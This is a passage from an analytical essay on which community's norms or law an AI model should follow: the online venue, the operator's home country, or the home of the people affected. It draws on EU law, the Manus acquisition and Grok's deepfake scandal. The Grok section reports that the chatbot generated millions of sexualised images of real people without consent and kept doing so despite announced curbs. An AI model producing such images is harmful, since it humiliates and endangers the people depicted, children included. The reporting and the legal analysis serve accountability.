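- *Infer and edit* first writes down the supposed norm and then applies it.
- *Contrastive* compares messages that followed the norm with the newcomer's messages that met with refusal.
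- *Theory of mind* keeps a running estimate of what each agent believes the norm to be.

The modules helped considerably, but unevenly. Direct edit, the simplest version, did best on average, following the norm about 61 per cent of the time. Infer and edit reached 63 per cent on Gemma 4 31B but only 6 per cent on the smaller Qwen3 8B. The modules also complied more often with norms that required inserting a symbol or fixed phrase (61 per cent) than with norms that required using a word an exact number of times (17 per cent).

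In a further experiment, individual established agents had habits that nobody enforced. The newcomer copied these too, and the setups that were best at following the real norm also copied the habits most. One module correctly identified that every message needed a lightning bolt, but its description of the norm also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". Versions designed to attend to refusals copied the habits somewhat less.

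Finally, the researchers made copying a disadvantage by capping the newcomer's messages at 200 words, telling it about the cap, and giving the established agents long-winded habits such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. Young children copy fewer pointless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage, but the models kept copying and hit the word limit. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half.

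### What invented norms can show about real forums

In some ways the test is harder than joining a real community. Real norms often have a purpose that a model can infer, many resemble norms in its training data, and a newcomer to a forum can ask a moderator. In other ways the test is easier, because both established agents always obey the norm and always punish breaches, whereas real members break their own rules and moderators miss some breaches. The experiments also cover only one newcomer at a time in a community whose norms are already settled. The figures for individual modules come from fairly small models, and stronger ones may be more selective. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would make mistakes on a camera forum.

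The copying result is more useful, because it identifies a mistake that would matter there. Suppose members habitually sign their posts with a list of the lenses they own, and moderators enforce a norm by deleting any accusation that comes without proof of payment. An agent that learns from what is common might invent a list of lenses for the buyer and leave out the receipt. Wynn and colleagues suggest looking for cause by asking whether the community would have punished the message if one feature had been different. If moderators remove posts silently, an agent may have too few examples to tell.

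Until models can do this reliably, inferred norms should have less authority than written ones. They can give the agent a reason to hold back, for example by softening an accusation, but they shouldn't justify anything that the written rules or the floor forbid. If a supposed norm would require something burdensome or unusual, the agent should ask a moderator first.

### When a venue's norms conflict with the law

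A community's customs may clash with the law of the country that hosts it or of a country where people read it. State law determines what the AI must or must not do, and the community's norms govern only the choices the law leaves open. If forum members routinely share pirated repair manuals, the AI doesn't join in. If a forum bans labels that mark posts as AI-written but the law requires them, the AI can comply with both by not posting.

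Deciding which state's law applies is harder, and communities themselves may not know. Libera.Chat's *News Archive* shows that the network raised money for legal advice about the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act and obtained an argument that the act doesn't cover it. The venue can't be the connecting factor here, because it selects only social norms. Readership is also a weak reason to apply a country's law to everything on a forum, because the strictest of the readers' governments would then decide for all of them.

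### Conversations without a venue

When the buyer talks over her anger with the assistant, no online community is present. The service has terms of use, but its customers never meet there, so they can't approve or disapprove of each other's conduct. An email to the dealer isn't sent within an online community either. In such cases the assistant can't use this factor to decide whose norms apply and has to use another.

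A community's norms can cover some private messages between its members but not others. The rules in english-chat's *Private Messaging*, written for a channel on Libera.Chat, apply to a private message only if it is reasonably related to the channel and both people are, or recently were, participants. Harassment falls under the network's policies instead. An agent could use the same test. The camera forum's norms would then cover a private message to another member about a sale there, but not one about the user's divorce. A family's group chat has no rules page, so the agent should ask the user what her relatives expect.

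These cases suggest that a venue should count as a community only if its members deal with each other regularly and someone other than the user can enforce its norms. These conditions would also keep the buyer from choosing the governing norms by opening an empty forum and writing its rules herself.

### How the venue scores

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Determinability | Strong for the venue, mixed for its norms | An agent has to know where it is posting, but unwritten norms are hard to infer |
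| Foreseeability | Strong for members, weak for outsiders | Members know their own forum, but the dealer can't know where a customer will complain |
| Resistance to manipulation | Mixed | A user can't easily change a forum's norms, but she can pick a more permissive forum |
| Membership | Strong | Members uphold the norms, and the user chose to take part |
| Protection | Strong for members, weak for outsiders | The norms reflect the interests of the people who are there |
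| Data economy | Strong | The agent needs no personal data about the user |

The venue should come first, ahead of the user's location or residence, for how an agent treats other members and for actions whose consequences stay inside the venue, such as a trade between players. The camera forum can therefore decide how much proof the warning needs and whether an assistant may post it. It has a much weaker claim to decide whether the warning may name the dealer's owner, because he never joined.

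## The home of the operator or developer

An assistant may not know where its user lives, and many conversations take place outside any online community, but the operator always knows where it is based. Under a home rule, the assistant follows the norms of the operator's home, whoever is using it. The company in Malta would run one assistant that follows Maltese norms, and that assistant would have the buyer complain to the dealer privately before it posted anything.

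A home rule is attractive mostly for practical reasons. The company has one set of norms to learn, and its staff already know most of them because they live by them. A firm of three people can't find out what sixty countries expect of a cheated buyer, and with any other factor it would have to start again whenever it gained a customer somewhere new. With a home rule, it can test the assistant before launch and know that the next customer won't change which norms apply. The assistant doesn't need a user's IP address or have to ask where they live, so it can serve anonymous users as well as any others.

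### The country-of-origin principle

European Union law has used a home rule for online services for more than twenty years. Under Article 3 of *Directive 2000/31/EC* (2000), usually called the E-Commerce Directive, each member state must make sure that the providers established on its territory comply with its rules. In return, the other member states may not restrict those providers' services for reasons within the field the directive covers, which includes a provider's behaviour, the content of its service and its liability. According to the preamble, supervision works best at the source, provided that the home authority protects all the Union's citizens and not only those of its own country.

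The principle does not remove the mandatory contract protections that consumers have in the country where they habitually live. Another member state can also take proportionate measures against a particular service to protect public policy, health, security or consumers. Except in urgent cases, it must first ask the home state to act and notify both that state and the European Commission. Providers based outside the Union do not benefit from the principle.

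For regulators, the directive works much like a connecting factor based on where the provider is established. Formally, though, it adds no rules of private international law, so it doesn't determine which country's law a court in Athens should apply to a claim for damages.

### Google Ireland v KommAustria

An Austrian law that took effect in 2021 tested the principle. It covered social networks and similar platforms wherever they were based, with fines of up to €10 million. Szpunar (2023), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, his advice to the Court of Justice, sets out what it required:

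- a procedure for handling users' reports of illegal content, and another for reviewing decisions to remove it;
- a public report every year, or every six months for platforms with over a million registered users;
- a responsible person with enough German to deal with the authorities.

A platform was exempt only if it had both fewer than 100,000 registered users and less than €500,000 in turnover in Austria, so whether the law applied depended on the market the platform served rather than where the company was based.

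The Irish subsidiaries of Google, Meta and TikTok asked the Austrian regulator, KommAustria, to declare that the law did not cover them. KommAustria declared that it did. The companies appealed, and Austria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice whether the exception for a particular service could justify a law covering a whole category of services. Ireland argued on Austria's side, although the companies' case rested on Ireland's authority over them.

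In November 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Austria. It reasoned that such laws would encroach on the home state's powers, undermine trust between member states and subject one platform to several sets of rules, according to its *Combating illegal content on the Internet* (2023). If all 27 member states had copied Austria's law, a large platform could have owed 54 reports a year. The court ruled against Italy in a similar case in May 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert.

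The ruling concerned who may impose such duties, not whether they were reasonable. By then the Union had adopted similar duties for all its members in the Digital Services Act, which, as Szpunar notes, leaves the country-of-origin principle in place. So the home rule operates among states that share much of their law and answer to the same court. The camera case involves neither shared law nor a shared court. Nobody in Malta has a duty to consider what Australians find humiliating, and there is no authority the dealer can complain to if the assistant ignores it.

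### Where is home?

A company can have several homes. Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks for its users, came from a company founded in Beijing. In mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters to Singapore, and in December Meta announced that it was buying it. The Wire China (2026) reports that the Singapore company belongs wholly to a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Suppose that in early 2026, with Meta as the new owner, a hotel in Brazil used Manus to answer its guests, and a data centre in Ireland did the computing. (The hotel and the data centre are invented.)

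| Anchor | Answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation of the parent company | Cayman Islands | Paperwork is enough to create it |
| Headquarters | Singapore | A company can move, as this one had a few months earlier |
| Ultimate owner | United States | It changes with a sale |
| Place of deployment | Brazil | A popular product has a hundred such places |
| Servers | Ireland | The operator can switch data centres without users noticing |

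China gave a sixth answer in April 2026, when it prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to unwind it, although the buyer was American and the seller Singaporean. It gave no reasons, but a Chinese disputes lawyer has tried to reconstruct them in an analysis published by the legal directory Chambers. The lawyer points out that the order referred to the "Manus project" rather than to a company, and that the project began in China and kept much the same product, technology and team when it moved. Meanwhile, Anthropic, which refuses to supply Chinese-controlled companies, had been supplying Manus with its model Claude. The Wire China took that as a sign that American firms no longer regarded Manus as Chinese.

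The E-Commerce Directive offers the most usable definition. A provider is established where it actually pursues its business from a fixed base for an indefinite period. Where its servers are and where people can open its website don't count. If it has several bases, the one that provides the service counts. If that is unclear, the provider is established where its activities for that service are centred. This rules out letterbox companies but leaves hard cases. For example, a version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) names Anthropic Ireland, Limited as the user's contracting party, while the company that develops the models is American. A designer would have to decide whether the service comes from the contracting party or from the people who shape the model. For norms of conduct, the people who shape the model seem the better choice.

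### Ownership as a test

Anthropic applies an ownership test when it decides whom to supply. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) bars companies that are controlled, through their ownership, from places where Anthropic doesn't sell, such as China, regardless of where they operate. This includes any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. Applying the 50 per cent rule means tracing each chain of shareholders upwards, noting where the corporate owners have their headquarters and adding up their shares. The test is meant to exclude a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary, for example, because Chinese companies had been using foreign subsidiaries to get access. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, mentions a growing number of such subsidiaries in Singapore.

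The 50 per cent line is clear, but an owner can stay below it. In *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder*, Dina (2026) reported in July that Tencent, a Chinese technology company, might take the biggest stake in Manus. The largest shareholder may hold only 30 per cent, which is below the line, so Anthropic would have to judge whether the stake amounted to control.

Ownership is also unstable. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) reports that by August Manus was leaving Meta, less than eight months after the acquisition was announced. If ownership selected the norms, the same product could have followed American norms with the hotel's guests in January and different ones by autumn. Anthropic looks at ownership because a government can compel companies under its control to share data or help its intelligence services. That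 is a good reason to refuse a customer, but it has no bearing on how an assistant should word a complaint.

### Whose norms would spread

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent AI agents available at the end of 2025. American companies developed 21 of them, including 13 from companies incorporated in Delaware. Five came from companies incorporated in China, and the other four came from Germany (two), Norway (one) and the Cayman Islands (Manus). A home rule based on incorporation would therefore give 70 per cent of these agents American norms and, if applied by state, would give 13 of them the norms of Delaware.

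Using the home of the model's developer would concentrate authority further. Almost all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which come from American companies, so even an agent built in Germany on GPT would follow American norms. Using the operator's home would spread authority more widely. Thirteen of the 30 products in the index are platforms on which other businesses build agents. If a Greek camera shop deployed one of these agents, the shop would be the operator and Greek norms would apply. The index gives only a rough idea of how many people each country's norms would reach, because it counts products rather than conversations and its entry criteria favour large companies.

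Users have a narrow choice of assistants when two countries supply 26 of 30 products. This weakens the argument that they accept the home rule by choosing an assistant, much as a reader who picks up a foreign newspaper accepts its tone. The Australian dealer made no such choice, but the rule would still subject him to Maltese norms because of an app on a stranger's phone.

A developer's home government already has considerable power over users abroad. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to sort users by nationality. No cascade can prevent a government from doing this. A home rule would also impose the customs of the developer's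 home community on users abroad, which is harder to justify because nobody compels the company to export them.

### Moving to a lax place

If a company's home determines which rules apply, the company has a reason to move. Companies do change countries partly to change how others classify them. Fortune (2026) calls Singapore a popular destination for Chinese companies seeking distance from their country of origin. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), Manus restructured because its investors feared scrutiny in the United States. It transferred 40 of its 120 employees and laid off the rest. The case shows that an AI company can move its home within months, but Manus was seeking Western capital, not lax rules. Hardly any company would relocate to escape a custom about complaints, which costs it nothing. Relocation is a greater risk where the home rule also selects law,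 because legal duties cost money.

Under Court of Justice case law restated in the E-Commerce Directive's preamble, a member state may act against a provider that directs all or most of its activity there but based itself elsewhere to evade that state's law. This safeguard would cover a company that sets up across the border to serve a single neighbouring country. It would rarely apply to an AI assistant with users in a hundred countries, because the assistant does not direct most of its activity to any one of them.

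A designer could instead define home as the place where the people who decide the assistant's behaviour work, and keep applying the old home's norms for a year after a move. China's approach in the Manus case, which is based on where a project's roots are, is even harder to evade. But according to the analysis published by Chambers, nobody can say in advance how much connection is enough. A small operator would therefore lose the certainty that made a home rule attractive.

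Users can still shop around. If the buyer finds the Maltese assistant too reticent, she can ask another company's assistant, which is much easier than moving house.

### A minimum standard or a last fallback

The home rule is easier to defend in a smaller role. Home norms could set a minimum for the operator's own conduct, such as how it handles complaints about its assistant, and other communities' norms could add to it. If people in Malta expect a reply within a week and people in Greece expect one within a day, the company can reply to its Greek customers within a day and satisfy both. This approach fails when two communities make opposite demands, as does applying the stricter state's rules to a commuter, so it shouldn't extend to what the assistant writes for users.

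The other possibility is to put the operator's home last in the cascade. Suppose an anonymous user asks for a polite way to decline an invitation, names no place and ignores a question about it. Only the operator's home then gives an answer. European Union law on defective products similarly applies the law of the maker's home as a last resort, if the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen sales of such a product in any of the countries that come first under the rule. It is better to end the cascade with a named community, which users and critics can check, than with a neutral style meant to belong to no community, which in practice would probably consist of habits the model picked up in training. The assistant can also tell the user which norms it assumed.

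### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run a copy. They then can't see who uses a copy or change how it behaves. Suppose a laboratory in China releases a model, and the Greek camera shop downloads it, trains it further on its own customer emails and runs it in its back office. The shop writes the system prompt, including any cascade. A rule that pointed to the developer's home would select Chinese norms, which the laboratory can't apply to the shop's copy and the shop has no reason to know.

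Control can be split even when nobody downloads the model. Staufer and colleagues describe agents built on the HubSpot platform as a joint product, because HubSpot can't anticipate every use and the business deploying the agent can't inspect the underlying model. But the operator decides what the agent is for and whom it deals with, both on a platform and with a downloaded model, so "home" should mean the operator's home. The developer's community still influences a downloaded model through its training, which is a reason to test the model's tendencies before deployment, but not to defer to them.

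If the buyer runs the model on her own laptop, she is both the user and the operator, so the operator's home adds nothing to habitual residence as a connecting factor. The country-of-origin principle would not help either, because it covers services provided at a distance and no company is providing one.

### Scoring the operator's home

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Determinability | Strong once a rule fixes the anchor | The operator knows where its staff work, though corporate groups leave some doubt |
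| Foreseeability | Strong for the operator, mixed for users, weak for third parties | EU providers must publish their address, but the dealer can't know which assistant a customer will use |
| Resistance to manipulation | Weak for incorporation, mixed for a real base | Moving staff is costly, but users can switch assistants in a minute |
| Membership | Weak | Most users and third parties have no part in the operator's community |
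| Protection | Weak | The dealer's protection depends on a company he has never dealt with |
| Data economy | Strong | The assistant needs no data about the user |

The operator's home shouldn't be the first connecting factor for any of the four types of interaction. It is useful as a last resort for private content, where a wrong guess leaves the user with a slightly odd turn of phrase that she can correct. For posts and actions that affect someone else, the assistant should use the operator's home only after it has looked for the community of the people affected.

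## The place of effect and the people affected

In late December 2025, the social network X began letting users edit any picture posted there with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Many users asked it to undress people. The Amsterdam District Court (2026) cites an estimate by the non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

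*Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes two restrictions that X announced on 14 January 2026. Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user, anywhere. Grok would also stop generating new images of real people in underwear or bikinis, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The editing ban acted as a minimum standard, while the generation ban used the user's location as its connecting factor.

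### The wrong person's location

Suppose a man asks Grok for a picture of a former colleague in her underwear. He is in a country that permits such images, and she lives in Amsterdam. The location-based block allows the request because of where he is, and her friends in Amsterdam can see the result within minutes. The same block would stop a woman in the Netherlands from generating a beach picture of herself that nobody else will see. It fails to protect the colleague and restricts someone who is harming nobody, because it depends on the user's location, while the harm falls on the person in the picture.

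The restrictions also did not fully work. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that Associated Press journalists found the editing tool still available on X and in Grok's own app the next morning. Euronews' *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) describes a similar finding by the non-profit AI Forensics. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters gave Grok photos of themselves and told it that the people shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January, according to *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions*. Grok's public account on X stopped producing such images in the same volume, but in June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes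 of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the platform still hosted some.

Most of this is evidence of weak filters, and little of it bears on the connecting factor. The Reuters reporters asked for edits of real photographs, which X said it had barred everywhere. But perfect filters would not have helped the woman in Amsterdam, because the block on generating the images was never meant to stop users in countries that allow them.

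### What the courts and regulators protected

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online abuse, took xAI and X to court in Amsterdam. The companies replied that their safeguards for real people had applied worldwide since 20 January. But on 9 March, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photo of a real man into a video of him undressing, and Grok did not check whether he had agreed. On 26 March the court banned Grok from undressing people who live in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. Golunova (2026) explains in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* that the court also banned making or distributing child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands, and set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

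The ban on undressing depends on where the person depicted lives, so it covers the man who is abroad. Offlimits (2026) concludes that because Grok does not check where the people in its pictures live, it can obey the order only by refusing to undress anyone, anywhere. The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* describes a narrower order, under which X may not offer Grok in the Netherlands until it complies. Offlimits won the case and has an interest in a broad reading, but its reasoning is sound for the part of the order about undressing, because withdrawing Grok from the Netherlands would not protect a Dutch woman from a user in Texas.

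British law instead locates the effect where someone encounters the image. Ofcom, the regulator, is investigating whether X failed to protect people in the United Kingdom from illegal content. NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* reports Ofcom's explanation that a platform can protect people in the UK while users elsewhere continue to see the content. This approach leaves a gap when a user makes an image in a private chat and doesn't share it. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, because the Online Safety Act does not cover that form of generation.

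Neither of the two large regulatory cases has ended. In October 2026, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open, with no provisional finding. The European Commission's investigation, opened in January, was still pending on 3 December. That day, Vergnolle (2026) wrote in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. A European Union ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect the same week.

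### Three European rules that follow effects

The EU's Rome II Regulation determines which law governs most claims for harm between people who have no contract. Under Article 4(1), it is the law of the country where the damage occurs. Suppose a company in Malta uses AI to fly delivery drones in Portugal, and one crashes through a greenhouse roof. Portuguese law governs the grower's claim, although the faulty instruction came from Malta. If a German supermarket that had ordered the grower's tomatoes also loses money, that indirect loss does not make German law apply. Article 4(2) makes an exception when both sides have their habitual residence in the same country, so Maltese law would govern if the grower were also habitually resident in Malta.

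According to the regulation's preamble, using the place of damage strikes a fair balance between the two sides. Someone who flies drones over Portugal can foresee causing harm there and can find out what Portuguese law requires. The grower can rely on the standard of care that applies where he put his greenhouse, and insure himself accordingly. The shared-residence exception is consistent with this balance, because two people who live in the same country usually know its rules and would probably go to court there.

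Article 4 does not cover violations of privacy or personality rights, including defamation. It therefore does not determine which law applies to fake nudes, or to any harm the camera warning does to the dealer's reputation. National rules apply instead, and they differ between countries. The Amsterdam judge did apply Rome II to the claims about child abuse material, but did not need to locate the damage because both sides had argued as if Dutch law applied, and the judge treated this as a choice of law.

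The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses targeting as a connecting factor. Under Article 3(2), it binds a company with no establishment in the Union if the company handles data about people in the Union in order to offer them goods or services or to monitor their behaviour there. Having a website that Europeans can open is not enough, but listing prices in a local currency can show that the company is seeking customers there. Targeting works well for users but less well for third parties. If an American uploads a photo of a woman in Amsterdam to an American app that serves only Americans, the app is not offering her goods or services.

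The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies to companies outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU. These companies must, for example, disclose that a deepfake is artificial. Treppoz (2026), in *Deepfakes and Private International Law*, points out that the Act's preamble refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU.

| Rule | What counts as the effect | The woman in Amsterdam, if her picture circulates only in Texas |
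|---|---|---|
| Rome II, Article 4(1) | Direct damage | Not covered, because the rule excludes personality rights |
| GDPR, Article 3(2) | An offer to people in the Union, or monitoring of them | Probably not covered if the service is aimed only at Americans |
| AI Act | Use of the output in the Union | Not covered |
| Online Safety Act | People in the United Kingdom encountering the content | Not covered |
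| Amsterdam order against Grok | Undressing a person who lives in the Netherlands | Covered |

"Place of effect" is therefore too vague to be a connecting factor. A designer has to choose among the place where people see the output, the place the operator targets and the home of the person the output harms. For content about a person, that person's home is the best choice. The woman is humiliated among people who know her, and her claim to protection should not depend on whether the man had an audience in Europe.

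Treppoz identifies another problem with copying the GDPR or the AI Act. Each specifies when European law applies but not when any other law does. France applies its copyright rules to a satellite broadcast if the signal goes up from France, and a court can generalise that rule so that German law applies if the signal goes up from Germany. The European digital laws are harder to generalise because they use several alternative factors. An Indian company can be bound by Indian law because it is based in India and by European law because Europeans use its output, even if the two require opposite things. A cascade needs a rule like the satellite rule, which selects a single community and treats all communities alike.

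### One deepfake, forty countries

Suppose a comedian in Madrid uses AI to make a realistic video in which a famous singer, who lives in Athens, forgets the words of her song. People in 40 countries watch it. In this example, 30 of the countries, including Greece, forbid realistic fakes of a person without consent, even as satire. The other ten, including Spain, allow them if they are labeled.

The older European approach divides the harm by country. In *Shevill* (1995), a woman sued a French newspaper in England, where it had sold only about 230 copies. The Court of Justice held that she could sue for all the harm in the country where the publisher was established, or sue in each country where the paper was distributed for only the harm done in that country. Treppoz explains that the court wanted to discourage claimants from shopping for the most favourable court, especially in the United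 Kingdom.

In *eDate* (2011), the court held that a person whose personality rights are infringed online can also sue in the country where she has her centre of interests, usually her habitual residence, and claim there for all the harm. The judges reasoned that a court there is best placed to assess the effect on her. Treppoz calls this a small revolution, because European law normally makes claimants sue in the defendant's home country. In 2017 the court added that a request to remove something from a website is "single and indivisible", so a court that can deal with only one country's share of the harm cannot order the removal.

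In 2008, the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, proposed a compromise for intellectual property infringement that happens everywhere at once. It appears in Section 321 of the institute's principles, which are available from the World Intellectual Property Organization.

1. The court may choose the law of one state, or a few states, closely connected to the dispute. It looks at where the parties live, where any relationship between them is centred, where they work and invest, and which markets they aim at.
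2. Either party may then prove that a particular country's law gives a different result.
3. The court adjusts the liability and the remedy for that country.

In the accompanying example, someone puts a 1930 film online. Copyright lasts 95 years in the owner's country and 50 in a third country. The court may apply the law of the owner's country to the whole case, but the defendant can reduce the damages by showing that the film is free to use in the third country.

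| Approach | The singer's case | An assistant that works the same way |
|---|---|---|
| *Shevill* | She sues in Spain for all the harm, or in each EU country for the harm there | Shows a labelled video in ten countries and hides it in 30 |
| *eDate* | She can sue in Greece for all the harm | Follows the Greek norm and declines to make the video |
| Section 321 | If her claim is about intellectual property, such as rights in her recordings, the court might choose Greek law and make exceptions for the ten countries | Starts from the Greek norm, but may show a labelled video in the ten countries |

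*Shevill* and *eDate* determine which court may hear a case, but that court must still find the applicable law. Italy uses the person's nationality to decide whether she has the right at all. Treppoz gives the example of the influencer Khaby Lame, assuming he lives in Italy and has only Senegalese nationality. An Italian court would use Senegalese law to decide whether he has a right to his image, and the law of the place of the wrong to decide what follows from a breach. In a 1988 French case, a newspaper that had published photos of Farah Diba, the widow of the Shah of Iran, argued that Iranian law gave her no such right. The court instead applied the law of the place of the wrong. A French draft code of 2022 would go further and apply the law of the injured person's centre of interests. If the singer lived in Paris, a French judge could then apply French law to the views in all 40 countries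 and order the video's removal worldwide, though Treppoz warns that the order might be hard to enforce in an American court.

The draft code's rule suits an assistant best because the assistant has to decide whether to make the comedian's whole video and can't make 25 per cent of it. Only a platform that controls who sees the video can later divide the audience by country. Section 321 has the same limit, and its drafters admit that arguing over exceptions could take as much litigation as applying every country's law in turn.

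A fair objection is that trusting a local court to assess harm, as the judges did in *eDate*, does not mean that local norms should bind a comedian in Madrid. In *Google v CNIL*, the court that decided *eDate* declined to read a European privacy right as applying worldwide by default. But that case concerned links to existing pages that people elsewhere might need, whereas here the assistant is creating something new about one person. Following the singer's norms restricts what the assistant makes about her, but the comedian can still joke about her himself or ask for a fake of someone whose community doesn't mind.

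### The European Parliament's draft of 2020

In October 2020, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a regulation on liability for AI, and attached a draft based on the place of harm. The regulation would have applied where an AI system caused harm "on the territory of the Union". Operators of high-risk systems would have been liable even without fault, and operators of other systems only if they were at fault. For these other systems, the law of the member state where the harm occurred would have determined the amount of compensation and the time limit for a claim.

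von Hein (2020), in *Forward to the Past*, called the draft a "regrettable step backwards". It had no exception for two people who live in the same country, no escape clause, and no way for the parties to choose a law. For victims of defective products, it was also less generous than Rome II, which usually looks first to the law of the victim's home. He compared it to American rules of the 1930s and wondered whether the members of parliament knew that the Union already had rules on the subject.

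His criticism has less force for an assistant than for a court, but it still has some. The parties can rarely agree on whose norms apply, because the dealer isn't in the conversation. The lack of an exception for people from the same home community matters more. If two friends from Athens are on holiday in Kyoto and one has an assistant write a teasing post about the other, the place of harm might be Japan, yet both would judge the post by Greek expectations. To apply such an exception, the assistant would need only one more fact, that the two share a home community, and it may already know this.

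The Commission never proposed the regulation. Its draft AI Act of April 2021 had no rules on civil liability or on the applicable law. In 2022 it proposed a narrower directive on AI liability, which it withdrew in 2025.

Cappiello (2026), in *Converging substantive and choice-of-law rules in AI-related harm*, argues that the EU has regulated AI but largely left open which law applies, which risks uneven enforcement between member states. She proposes designing substantive and choice-of-law rules together or, failing that, revising the existing rules on applicable law. Pinheiro (2026), in *Law Applicable to International AI Torts, A Note on a Forthcoming Contribution*, announces proposals that will appear in full in May 2027, and observes that existing EU instruments already govern most of the questions. The two views are compatible, because Rome II covers a crashed drone whether or not the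 AI Act mentions applicable law. But Rome II does not cover fake images or damaged reputations either, and these are the harms an ordinary assistant is most likely to cause.

### When the user can't know where someone lives

The drone company can see on a map where its drones fly, but the camera buyer may know only the name of an online shop. If Australian norms govern her post, she is subject to a standard she had no way of discovering, and the assistant may know no more than she does.

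The norms of the affected person's home should apply when the assistant can tell from the task itself where that home is, for example from the shop's address on the receipt or the country in a profile the user has pasted in. Applying them only if the user knew the location would reward users for saying nothing. The AI Act's test of intention has a similar weakness, since the man who wants a picture of his former colleague can say that he never meant anyone in Amsterdam to see it. The assistant should not go looking for a stranger's home. If the task doesn't reveal it, the assistant moves to the next factor.

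On Offlimits' reading, the Amsterdam order led to a worldwide restriction because Grok could not tell which people the order protected. This is the right outcome for undressing people without consent, a harm so serious that a designer should put the prohibition in the floor, where it applies wherever people live. But the same logic could spread a much more contestable norm. If a country forbade unflattering pictures of anyone living there, an assistant that could not identify its residents would have to refuse unflattering pictures of everybody. Not knowing where someone lives should therefore never be a reason to apply the norm of every place where they might live.

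Businesses can often identify the people their AI agents will affect. Nannini and colleagues argue that the first compliance task for a company that provides an AI agent is a complete inventory of what the agent does and whom it affects. A recruitment agent, for example, affects applicants, whose addresses are on their CVs, so the operator can decide in advance whose norms the rejection letters will follow.

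### Several people with opposed norms

Suppose the camera shop turns out to have two owners. One lives in Australia, where naming an owner is a humiliation. The other lives in a country where people think an accusation against a whole firm is cowardly, because it casts suspicion on every employee, and expect a complaint to name the person responsible. (Both norms are invented.)

The assistant can often split the content by person, treating each as his own community expects. It leaves out the Australian owner's name and gives the other man's if he was responsible for the sale. This doesn't work when the text can't be divided, for instance if the two share a surname.

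In such cases, it is better to prefer the version that is easier to correct. If leaving out the surname turns out to be wrong, the buyer can add it later, but she can't make people forget it once she has posted it. Deciding by the number of people on each side would let a large group override the one person a post humiliates, and an assistant can't reliably measure whose feelings are stronger.

### Letting the strictest norm win

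A simpler rule would have the assistant identify every community its output affects and follow the most restrictive community's norms. Nobody would lose the protection of their own community, and the assistant would not have to rank the communities. Companies already do something like this when they show all their customers a safety notice that one state requires.

The more communities a post reaches, the more likely it is that at least one forbids it. Suppose each country has a 5 per cent chance of forbidding a given post, independently of the others. The chance that at least one forbids it is just under 10 per cent with two countries and 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 per cent, with 40. Real norms cluster by region and religion, so the true figure would be lower, but a post that reaches the whole world would still almost always break some community's norms. The most restrictive community would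 have a veto over what everyone else may read, and a government could silence criticism abroad by making its own rules stricter.

The rule also works only if norms can be ranked from lenient to strict. The Greek norm requires the buyer to warn others at once, and the Maltese norm requires her to wait. If the assistant treats silence as the strict option, it implicitly ranks a duty to keep quiet above a duty to speak. This would harm other people who might buy from the same dealer, because the buyer would not warn them at once.

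Applying the strictest norm is acceptable only when a post directly concerns a few identifiable people and the norms protect them. If an assistant is sharing a photo of three friends and one comes from a community where people ask before posting a child's picture, it can ask all three first. Asking takes little effort, and no reader has a claim to the photo. Readers' communities should not count when identifying the strictest norm, because most of the 40 countries in the singer's case are involved only as an audience.

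### People in power

Following the affected person's norms can extend a government's censorship to people who have left the country, a drawback that is not apparent in the camera case. The dissident who witnessed a police beating has escaped abroad and asks for help writing about the commander who ordered it. The commander is the person affected, and he lives in a country that punishes criticism of the police. Under this factor, his country's norms would decide what the assistant may write, even though the dissident no longer lives there.

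The factor should therefore protect people in their private capacity and leave out what they do in public office. The norms of the commander's home still govern his marriage and medical history, but not the order he gave. For the order, the assistant takes the norms from the next factor on its list. A business owner is somewhere in between. It seems reasonable to let Australian norms decide whether the buyer may name the owner, but not whether she may tell other customers that the shop kept her money. Otherwise, a community of traders could shield its members from all complaints by adopting a norm against complaining.

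### Rating the home of the person affected

The ratings below assume that the designer defines the effect by the affected person's habitual residence.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Determinability | Weak to mixed | The assistant often doesn't know where a stranger lives, though a business may have the address |
| Foreseeability | Strong for the person affected, mixed for the user | People know their own community's norms, but a customer may know only a shop's name |
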